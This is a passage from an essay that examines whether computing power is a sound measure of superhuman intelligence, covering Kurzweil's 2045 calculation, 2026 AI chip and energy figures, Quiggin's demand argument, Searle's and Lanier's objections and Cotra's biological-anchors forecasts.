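Over the years, Kurzweil has also changed both the size of the increase and what is increasing. Besides the billionfold figure, his 2005 book describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", achieved by merging with machines. In interviews he has also said that people will multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. In 2024 he put the factor in the millions.

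| Where | Multiplier | What becomes more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 book, on estimates of the brain | Trillions | Human intelligence, after merging with machines |
| 2005 book, on the date | A billion | The machines produced in one year, compared with all human intelligence in 2005 |
| 2005 book, on the limits set by physics | Trillions of trillions | Machine intelligence, compared with all of civilisation |
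| Interviews | A billion | People who have merged with AI |
| 2024 book | Millions | People who have merged with AI, compared with what biology gave them |

The multiplier could be the same for machines and people. If ten billion people shared 10^35 cps equally, each would have 10^25, equivalent to a billion brains on the 2005 estimate. But this works only if everyone merges with the machines and all the computing goes to enhancing people. Connecting chips to brains is a separate forecast from producing them. In 2005 Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to make the connection. In 2024 he wrote of adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so the extra computing would happen in data centres. A world with 10^35 cps of machines but no such connection would meet the 2005 condition for the date without anyone being enhanced.

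With the smaller multiplier, giving ten billion people a million times the power of a 10^14 cps brain takes 10^30 cps, 100,000 times less than the 10^35 in the original calculation. That is nearly 17 fewer doublings, which at 16 months each would move the calculated date from 2076 to about 2054. Kurzweil doesn't present the change as a revision, and he may mean "millions of times" loosely. But he kept the 2045 date even though the target is far lower, so it's hard to believe that the date still comes from the calculation.

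### The world's AI chips in 2026

Researchers now estimate the world's stock of AI computing power by counting chips. They convert each type into an equivalent number of H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an article for Epoch AI, put the total at around 20 million H100s in May 2026. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and *Compute & Hardware*, an online overview of the subject, uses the same conversion. The stock was therefore about 2 × 10^22 operations a second:

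| One brain | Brains in the world's AI chips | Share of ten billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 200 million | 2% |
| 10^16 | 2 million | 0.02% |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI makes the conversion by comparing the chips' top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The totals cover AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which Epoch AI considers the vast majority. They exclude personal computers and telephones, which Kurzweil's total includes.

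Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that the stock of AI computing capacity has multiplied by 3.3 every year since 2022. At that rate it would have approached 40 million H100s by December 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projects 100 million by December 2027. That would equal a billion human brains if each performs 10^14 operations a second, or ten million if each performs 10^16.

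If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 10^26 operations a second in 2033, which agrees well with the low end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s. But it would not reach 10^35 until about 2051, because this growth is slower than the nearly fivefold annual rate that his calculation requires between 2032 and 2045.

The growth also has a different cause from the one he expected. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys rose by only about 49% a year, so most of the increase must come from higher spending. Spending would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year to account for the rest. You's estimate of annual investment in AI computing is hundreds of billions of dollars. If spending started at $500 billion a year and grew at that rate, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy in about seven years. After that, and probably well before, growth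 in computing would have to come mainly from cheaper chips.

Kurzweil's total is also too high because he multiplies all spending by the computing power per dollar of a cheap personal machine, and today's spending buys less than that. The stock grew by roughly ten million H100s in 2025, or 10^22 operations a second. If that cost $400 billion, each $1,000 bought 2.5 × 10^13 operations a second, about a ninth of what a $999 graphics card offers in the same 16-bit format. Data-centre chips cost much more than gaming cards, and the money also pays for buildings, networks and cooling.

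His calculation also leaves out electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million H100s counted in January needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. Ten gigawatts would power 500 million human brains at 20 watts each. With equally efficient chips, 10^26 operations a second would take nearly 70 terawatts, more than three times humanity's current total energy use.

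Even perfect chips of the ordinary kind would need about 300 terawatts to do 10^35 calculations per second, if each calculation erases one bit at Landauer's minimum energy. That is 15 times humanity's present energy use. Kurzweil saw this problem and hoped to avoid it with reversible computing. An ordinary computer discards its intermediate results, and erasing them releases heat. A reversible computer would keep them and then run the program backwards to the start, using energy only to copy out the answer and correct errors. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way in principle. Today's AI chips aren't reversible, so the 2045 date depends on a new kind of computer as well as cheaper computation.

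### Who would buy it all?

The economist John Quiggin raised a different objection when the book came out. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he accepted that computing might become a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and asked what people would do with it. If computers did mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. But digital technology might instead take over more and more of the economy, as it had with photography and music, and each new sector would begin to improve as fast as computers. Productivity growth in communications had been 4 or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to 70% around 1990 in the parts that could go digital. Quiggin thought a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even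 if it wasn't quite Kurzweil's Singularity.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price of computation halves and people buy twice as much, their spending stays the same and the elasticity is one. If they buy more than twice as much, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and if they buy less, its share falls. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because the economy keeps growing at its familiar rate of about 3% only when the elasticity is very close to one.

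Kurzweil's calculation is on that knife-edge. He keeps spending at $1 trillion while the price of computation falls by a factor of a billion, so he implicitly assumes an elasticity of exactly one. Other values give very different results:

| Elasticity | Yearly spending in the mid-2040s | Production compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $32 million | 32,000 times |
| 0.9 | $126 billion | 126 million times |
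| 1 | $1 trillion | 1 billion times |
| 1.1 | $8 trillion | 8 billion times |
| 1.5 | $32,000 trillion | 32 trillion times |

The last row is possible only if the economy grows to hundreds of times its present size. In the first row, the world produces 32,000 times humanity's computing power each year and spends less on it than a small town spends on its schools. Such a world would pass Kurzweil's test of parity many times over, yet computing would hardly matter to its economy. Quiggin's most useful point against a definition based on computing power is that a huge quantity of computation may indicate an enormous change, or only that computation has become so cheap that the quantity matters little.

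Quiggin's readers had some good replies. One argued that elasticity is a symptom, not a cause. If computers can take over nearly everything, they will, and economists will afterwards measure a high elasticity. Another thought that demand lagged because new uses need supporting technologies first. Digital cameras, for example, offered few advantages until people had cheap storage, email and the web. This reader expected the elasticity to stay above one and thought the pace would depend on how fast the supporting technologies developed. A third thought that the outcome depended on whether AI was possible, because without it computers would still have to work with people, whose brains hadn't improved in a long time.

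Quiggin repeated the argument in a longer review, *Singularity draft review* (2005), and added that progress outside computing had become very slow, with Americans spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil in the comments, answered that computing had grown exponentially for a century through five kinds of hardware, and that physics allowed far more growth. His reply addressed supply, but Quiggin had objected about demand. Emerson also conceded that such trends are more useful qualitatively than quantitatively, especially for predicting when the Singularity might come.

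Kurzweil had already discussed transport in the book, where he said he thought it had reached a plateau partly because people could communicate instead of travelling. He expected that once tiny machines could build almost any product from information and cheap raw materials, energy and transport would in effect become information technologies and improve as fast as computers. If so, demand for computation would have almost no limit. But this is a forecast about manufacturing, and the falling price of chips is little evidence for it.

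Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, joking in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke doesn't suit a year in which AI systems proved major theorems, but his economic question holds up better. When he reposted the review in November, under the title of his first, shorter piece from 2005, Quiggin (2026) asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough, as AI became cheaper, to pay for the data centres. He expected coding and mathematics to change radically, but found it "a bit more plausible" that many other fields would be largely unaffected and that investors would lose most of their money. He added that nobody could tell for sure.

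The chip figures seem to contradict Quiggin. If computing power per dollar rises by 49% a year and the stock more than triples, a simple calculation gives an elasticity of about three. However, AI models have also become much more capable since 2022, so people would have wanted more computation even at the old price. Companies are also buying the chips in the hope of future revenue, and Quiggin is asking whether that revenue will arrive.

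In 2005 he had suggested a reason demand might stay near the knife-edge. Many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which each equal step of improvement takes several times as much computation as the last. If intelligence is a problem like this, a billionfold increase in computation would produce a limited number of steps.

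## Whether more computation means more intelligence

If each further step of intelligence takes several times as much computation as the last, a machine with the computing power of a billion brains isn't a billion times as intelligent as one brain. Kurzweil's argument for 2045 assumes that it is. With C for computing power and I for intelligence, he needs this inference:

if C(machine) = N × C(brain), then I(machine) = N × I(brain)

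The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, which discusses *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, complains that Kurzweil translates computing power directly into mental power "without undue worry" about old philosophical problems. The translation relies on four premises:

- The machine's computation is useful.
- Its software is as good as a brain's.
- Capacities add up, so that N times the computation does N times as much.
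- Intelligence has a scale on which "N times" means something.

A plain compute-equivalence definition needs only a weaker claim than the last of these, namely that a machine with more computing power than a brain is more intelligent by some amount.

### A rock, a sum and an empty data centre

Kurzweil's rock performs as much raw computation as 10^26 brains, at 10^16 cps per brain. Kurzweil puts its useful computation at perhaps 1 cps, because a person can drop it from a certain height to find out how long things take to fall. By that measure, the same rock equals a ten-quadrillionth of a brain.

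A stone dropped from five metres lands after about a second, but this is a calculation only if someone chooses the height, times the fall and treats the result as an answer. The philosopher John Searle made a general version of this objection when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books (1999). He argued that a computer is just a circuit with rapidly changing voltages, and that those changes add 2 and 2 only because people interpret them that way. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, raised a similar doubt in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), where he wrote that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater.

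If they are right, an object doesn't have an amount of computation in the way that it has a weight. This seldom matters for computers, because a chip's designers decide which voltages stand for which numbers, and anyone can check its sums. It matters more for rocks and brains, which nobody designed. Searle and another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, had gone further and objected that a rock's moving particles might even count as a mind under a suitable interpretation. Moravec accepted this, but replied in his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999) that such interpretations are too complex for us to use, so these minds can't affect our everyday experience. His position may be consistent, but a method by which even a rock can count as a mind doesn't help us decide which machines are intelligent.

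Kurzweil's own way of separating useful computation from the rest is his equivalence principle. Suppose that two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. One adds them one at a time, which takes about a million additions. The other multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halves the result. Both arrive at 500,000,500,000, so under the principle the slow program gets credit for only the two or three steps of the quick one:

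useful computation = cost of the cheapest method that gives the same results

This formula no longer includes the amount that the machine actually computes. To apply it, we have to establish what the machine achieves and then look for the way of achieving it that needs the least computation. The principle therefore measures performance, in units of calculations per second. It is also hard to apply, because people rarely know the most efficient method. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems, admittedly artificial ones, have no fastest program.

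Defining superhuman intelligence by computing power also makes it hard to classify an idle data centre. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can do about 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to 10,000 brains on Kurzweil's 2005 figure. If the definition counts capacity, the data centre is superhuman even when idle. If it counts the calculations performed, the operators could make the data centre superhuman by having every chip repeatedly add zero to zero. A defender might answer that people remain intelligent while they sleep. That seems fair for a data centre with a capable program stored and ready to start. But a data centre without such a program has the same chips and speed, and would not be intelligent even when running.

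### The quality of the software

Lanier accepted that computers would keep getting faster and expected a millionfold improvement in about thirty years, but he complained that software didn't improve with them. Around 1990 his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop, but the indexing took all night.

Lanier explained that faster machines also come with bigger problems, and the work often grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about 50 million for 10,000, so ten times the data needs about a hundred times the computation. Different parts of the machine also improve at different rates. Lanier's disks had grown faster than the connections to them, creating a bottleneck. He saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome such problems without new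 intellectual achievements, and his *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) denied that these achievements were inexorably speeding up.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said programs responded slowly because users kept demanding that they do more. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words and made many mistakes. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words and was much more accurate. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over twenty years, that makes programmers about ten times as productive and processors a million times as cost-effective. These figures show that software improves, but the large gap also supports Lanier's point that hardware progress is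 a poor guide to how fast software improves.

Kurzweil had a better answer to another of Lanier's complaints, that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He replied that explicitly programmed logic has this weakness, but that methods such as neural networks can become more complex without becoming more brittle. Today's chatbots, which run on neural networks, cope with misspelt and half-finished questions that most programs in 2000 could not have handled.

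The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same objection in 2008, telling *IEEE Spectrum* that sheer processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". This is a good reply to the compute-equivalence definition, but not to Kurzweil, who had said repeatedly that power was not enough, or to Moravec, who thought that researchers would find the right programs once they had machines fast enough to try them on.

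Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued the point in more detail in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires somebody to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect human-level AI by 2045. They thought efforts to understand the brain run into a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. In another extract, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration of brain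 science.

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which already dealt with such arguments. One of the book's better answers uses the example of the cerebellum, which has only a few types of neurons and a basic wiring pattern that repeats billions of times. A region like this can be enormously complicated in detail and still have a fairly simple design, and someone who understands the pattern doesn't have to study every copy. However, the cerebellum is unusually regular, so the argument may not apply as well to the rest of the brain.

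Kurzweil had also told Lanier about the biochemists of 1985, who had just spent a year sequencing a ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. They were too pessimistic, but the comparison has a weakness, because sequencing repeats one operation billions of times, while understanding the brain may require a new idea for each region.

The complexity brake did not stop AI researchers, who built language models without first understanding the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers had allowed for this in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on an earlier article. He argued that machine learning might take a route quite different from human intelligence, so its builders would not need to understand their own minds completely.

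Kurzweil's 2011 reply also quotes an example of how much software can improve. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better methods a factor of 43,000. A 1988 computer with the new methods would therefore have needed about 17 hours, and a 2003 computer with the old methods about a month. A definition based on computing power would rank the 2003 computer roughly a thousand times higher, even though it would have taken longer to solve the problem.

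### Searle's slow room

Searle granted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil had forecast about computing power, but held that it was irrelevant to consciousness and understanding. He imagined a man in a room who doesn't know chess. People hand him symbols that, unknown to him, describe a chess position. He looks up what to do in a rule book and hands back other symbols. With a good enough rule book, he wins games without understanding chess. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand chess either, and that faster hardware would only shuffle the symbols faster. He added that a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

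In a reply printed in The New York Review of Books in May 1999, Kurzweil argued that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only a small part of the system, just as a single neuron is only a small part of a person who understands English. He wrote that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest pizza, and that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" brain of that sort. Searle answered that this phrase is ambiguous, because a pocket calculator is equivalent to him in producing answers to sums but not in producing the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

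Defining superhuman intelligence by performance does not require settling this dispute. Searle himself thought it legitimate to call a chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov, in the sense that it gets better results. He called that sense metaphorical, but it is close to the one Good and Bostrom use. His argument is no reason to doubt that machines will outperform people.

In his letter, Moravec estimated that a person following such rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of genuinely intelligent conversation. If Moravec and Kurzweil are right that the whole system understands what it is saying, then it understands as well as an ordinary speaker does, only about 1.6 trillion times more slowly. The measure, calculations per second, could therefore fall by a factor of more than a trillion while the quality of the thinking stayed the same.

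### Faster mice and more people

A mind can also run faster without becoming more intelligent. Moravec estimated that a mouse has a thousandth of a human's computing power, so a mouse's mind running a thousand times faster would match a person's in calculations per second. It would get through a two-year mouse lifetime in under 18 hours and might learn a maze in moments, but the extra speed would not enable it to do algebra. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

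Speeding up a person would achieve much more. A mathematician running a thousand times faster would do a year's work in about nine hours, and could write down each result and build on it. The value of speed therefore depends on what the mind can already do. In his 2010 article, Chalmers treated an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence as logically independent. In his reply to commentators, he made a similar point about what a system can compute in principle. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing system, yet they differ enormously in intelligence.

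A defender of the measure could use the extra computation to give the mouse a bigger brain instead of a faster one. That seems better, since brains grew much bigger as small mammals evolved into people. But a bigger brain also has more memory and different connections, so the result would no longer be a mouse's mind with only more computing power.

What about a billion copies of one average person? They have exactly a billion brains' worth of computing power, and if the task is to sort a billion photographs, they will finish about a billion times sooner than one person would. When some steps have to wait for others, the gain is much smaller. A rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the limit:

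speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If people can divide 95% of a job among themselves, a billion of them finish it only twenty times sooner than one person would, because the remaining 5% takes just as long. Real teams also lose time to communication, as Moravec's robot program did on the Connection Machine.

Copies are most useful for problems with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a billion attempts should produce about a thousand successes. But copies of a person who start from the same place tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and no number of copies will solve a problem that is entirely beyond that person's ability.

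A 1999 chess game gives a rough example of what happens when many brains are combined. Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of expert advisers, and he won. Together they played far better than their average member could have alone, but nowhere near 50,000 times better.

### Ratios of intelligence

Even if capacities did add up, "a billion times as intelligent" would need a scale with a meaningful zero. Weight has one, so four kilograms is twice two kilograms, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C because the Celsius scale lacks one. IQ lacks one too. Test-makers set the average at 100 and score people by their distance from it, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Searle ranked himself above his dog in intelligence without giving either a number. His reasons were that he has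 mental processes the dog can't have and solves problems it can't solve.

In chess, an advantage in computation can be much larger than the resulting advantage in ability. Chess ratings measure ability only relative to other players. A lead of 400 points predicts that the stronger player will score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, whether they are beginners or masters. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Searle estimated that a good human player examines a few hundred at most. By that estimate, Deep Blue examined about a million times as many positions as a good human player, yet it beat Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½.

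Chalmers also needs some measure of intelligence, because his argument for an intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so the conclusion would still be important. He added that his argument doesn't depend on equating intelligence with information-processing. This reasonably defends the claim that machines could get far ahead of us, but it doesn't provide the zero point that Kurzweil's factor of a billion requires.

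A forecaster could instead get a meaningful ratio by counting output, such as theorems proved per year. This would measure how much a machine produces, but a machine that can prove a billion easy theorems may still be unable to prove a hard one.

### Computing power as a proxy

The best defence of counting computation is to compare machines that use the same method, rather than rely on the ratios. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made such a comparison around 1980 with his chess computer, Belle. He played versions of the program against one another, each looking a different number of moves ahead. Each extra move of look-ahead took several times as much computation and added very roughly 200 points to the program's rating, with smaller gains at greater depths. Since the program's knowledge of chess stayed the same, the extra computation must have caused the improvement.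 Moravec's evidence from computer vision includes no comparison as well controlled as this.

For machines like these, computation is a fair proxy for ability, because the version that computes more will reliably play better. In the peer commentary that Hanson opened, Moravec said scale mattered much more than most people in AI thought. The gains that researchers later measured from enlarging neural networks support him.

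However, each step can require a large increase in computation. A chess program that examines every sequence of moves, with about 40 choices each time, needs 40 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. A billionfold increase therefore lets it look between five and six moves further. A standard shortcut, which skips moves that can't affect the result, doubles that gain at best.

Engine power is a similar proxy for a car's top speed. Because of air resistance, the power a car needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the power adds only about 26% to the top speed. Buyers can still use horsepower to compare two similar cars. It is much less useful for comparing a car with a tractor, and it can't predict the speed of a car that lacks other necessary parts, such as wheels.

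How much extra computation helps also depends on the task. A cheap phone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a billion times more computing power would not improve its game. Mathematics has no such limit, so more computation can keep producing better results as long as the method can use it.

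## Computation for running a mind and computation for training one

The chess machine Belle needed computation only while it played, because people had written its program by hand. A program that learns also needs computation before anyone can use it. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a system by learning, and running compute is the computation per second that the finished system needs. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second for the brain and Kurzweil's of 10^16 are both estimates of running compute, and they leave out the computation needed to produce the program.

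GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how far apart the two can be. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and it learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running takes two:

- Training: 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = about 3 × 10^23 FLOP
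- Running at five tokens a second, roughly a person's reading speed: 2 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 5 = about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Running GPT-3 at reading speed takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A computer of that speed would need about 5,000 years to do as much computation as GPT-3's training took. Graphics cards passed that speed years before GPT-3 existed, although they lacked the memory to hold it.

Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he imagined robot makers training their programs on factory supercomputers, which he called "decoupling training from use". On his figures, a machine a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer would do 10^17 operations a second and complete thirty years of a brain's computation in 11 days. The first supercomputer that fast was Summit, in 2018. But Moravec never added the factory's computing to his forecast, which he based on the price of the computer inside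 the robot.

### A lifetime of computation

The simplest way to turn an estimate of the brain's computing speed into an estimate of training computation is to count a person's first thirty years as the training. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^14 operations a second does about 10^23 operations in that time, and one that does 10^16 a second does about 10^25.

AI developers passed the lower mark with GPT-3 and the upper one with the generation of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, which it considers similar to GPT-4 in training compute, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an outside estimate of up to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which probably include Anthropic's Mythos 5.

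| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10^14 per second | Lifetimes at 10^16 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 13,000 | 130 |

Nothing special happened at either mark. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but could not do most of what a thirty-year-old does at work. The models of 2026 have proved major theorems. But when Epoch AI tried six of them, including the two most capable, on its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for an employee, according to a November 2026 entry in its *Publications*.

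More training compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other companies had made.

The lifetime sum also assumes that a newborn brain starts from nothing and that machines learn as efficiently as children do. Readers argued about both assumptions in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), a post by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. One reader thought that people learn language from the equivalent of a few billion tokens, at least a hundred times fewer than models get. Another pointed out that, by the first reader's figures, a child's senses deliver about 10^15 bits, far more than any language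 model had received. Whether people or machines learn more efficiently therefore depends on whether sights and sounds count as training data.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, Cotra wrote the best-known successor to Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, a long draft report on when a project would be able to afford to train a "transformative model". She defined this as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, so computing power alone would not qualify a machine.

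However, the Industrial Revolution doesn't come with a number of FLOP. Cotra had to get one from somewhere, so she used biology, and spread her bets over several ways of reading it. Epoch AI summarises these "anchors" as follows:

| Anchor | What it takes as the cost of training | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
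| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 30 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were far too low.

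She adjusted her lifetime figure upwards, to much more than 10^23 or 10^25, for two reasons. Things that people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that any system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of being transformative, which didn't seem right to her. For the evolution anchor, at the other extreme, she assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Over some 600 million years, the anchor's total of 10^41 FLOP comes to about 5,000 FLOP/s for each animal.

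The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, and their calculation has three factors:

training compute = computation per subjective second × number of data points × horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. The horizon length is the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a change has improved or worsened the model. Suppose a model needs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and must train on 2 × 10^13 data points. If each data point lasts one subjective second, training takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If each lasts a subjective year, as it might for a model learning to run a company, training takes about 6 × 10^36 FLOP. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and no measurement of the brain can determine it.

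She then estimated when someone could afford this much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

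In its summary, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. That seems right, and it is a weakness. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, but the FLOP figures would be the same if the target were a machine that writes good novels.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. One reason was that her starting price for computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times too high. The reason she listed as most important was a change in what she thought a transformative model had to do. She had previously imagined a model doing almost everything that remote workers do, especially in science. Now she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon deliver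 the rest.

One of Cotra's smaller changes made her forecast later, and it exposes a problem with fixing the size of the model by the size of the brain. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published early "scaling laws", formulas for how a language model's errors shrink as it gets more parameters, data and computation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected them with a model called Chinchilla, showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. The correction let developers get better models for the same money, but in Cotra's framework it implied a later date because a network of a fixed, brain-like size now seemed to need more data. A reader objected that the old training method still worked, so discovering a more efficient one could hardly make the goal more distant. The objection holds unless a transformative model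 must be as large as a brain, as the anchors assume.

### Which inputs were wrong?

Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Cotra's method was mostly sound and that its result was wrong because of a single input. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computation were fairly accurate. But they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was 200%, a tripling. Effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold.

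A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. If training requires 10^33 FLOP and the starting point is GPT-3's 3 × 10^23, the gap is a factor of about three billion. Closing it takes 17 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and nine years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2029. Cotra's median was later than 17 years would suggest because she expected growth to slow after 2025. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, he got 2030.

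Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for her model because researchers find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for a transformative task.

Alexander's defence doesn't test whether 10^33 FLOP is the right requirement. Correcting the growth rates gives a date that agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but that agreement isn't evidence for the requirement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attacks the requirement itself. It compares Alexander's claim that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that removing them barely changes the result, to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth that allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival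 of helpful aliens. The middle of such a forecast might be reasonable, but nobody would trust the process that produced it.

Cotra has continued to find her forecasts too slow. She now works at METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering felt "much too conservative" a month later.

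### Chips, money and methods

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The amount of compute a dollar buys has risen 49% a year, and multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper compute. Companies also train models for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018.

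It is much harder to say how much of the models' ability comes from the extra compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, with the developer and release date held constant. With ten times the compute, a model that got half the questions right would get 69%, and one that got 90% would get 95%.

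Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. They estimate that training compute grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier, while methods shared across the field made training only 7.5 times as efficient. The 5,000-fold estimate looks too high. It compares GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and would put GPT-4.5's training compute at roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Still, even a 500-fold increase would be far larger than the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

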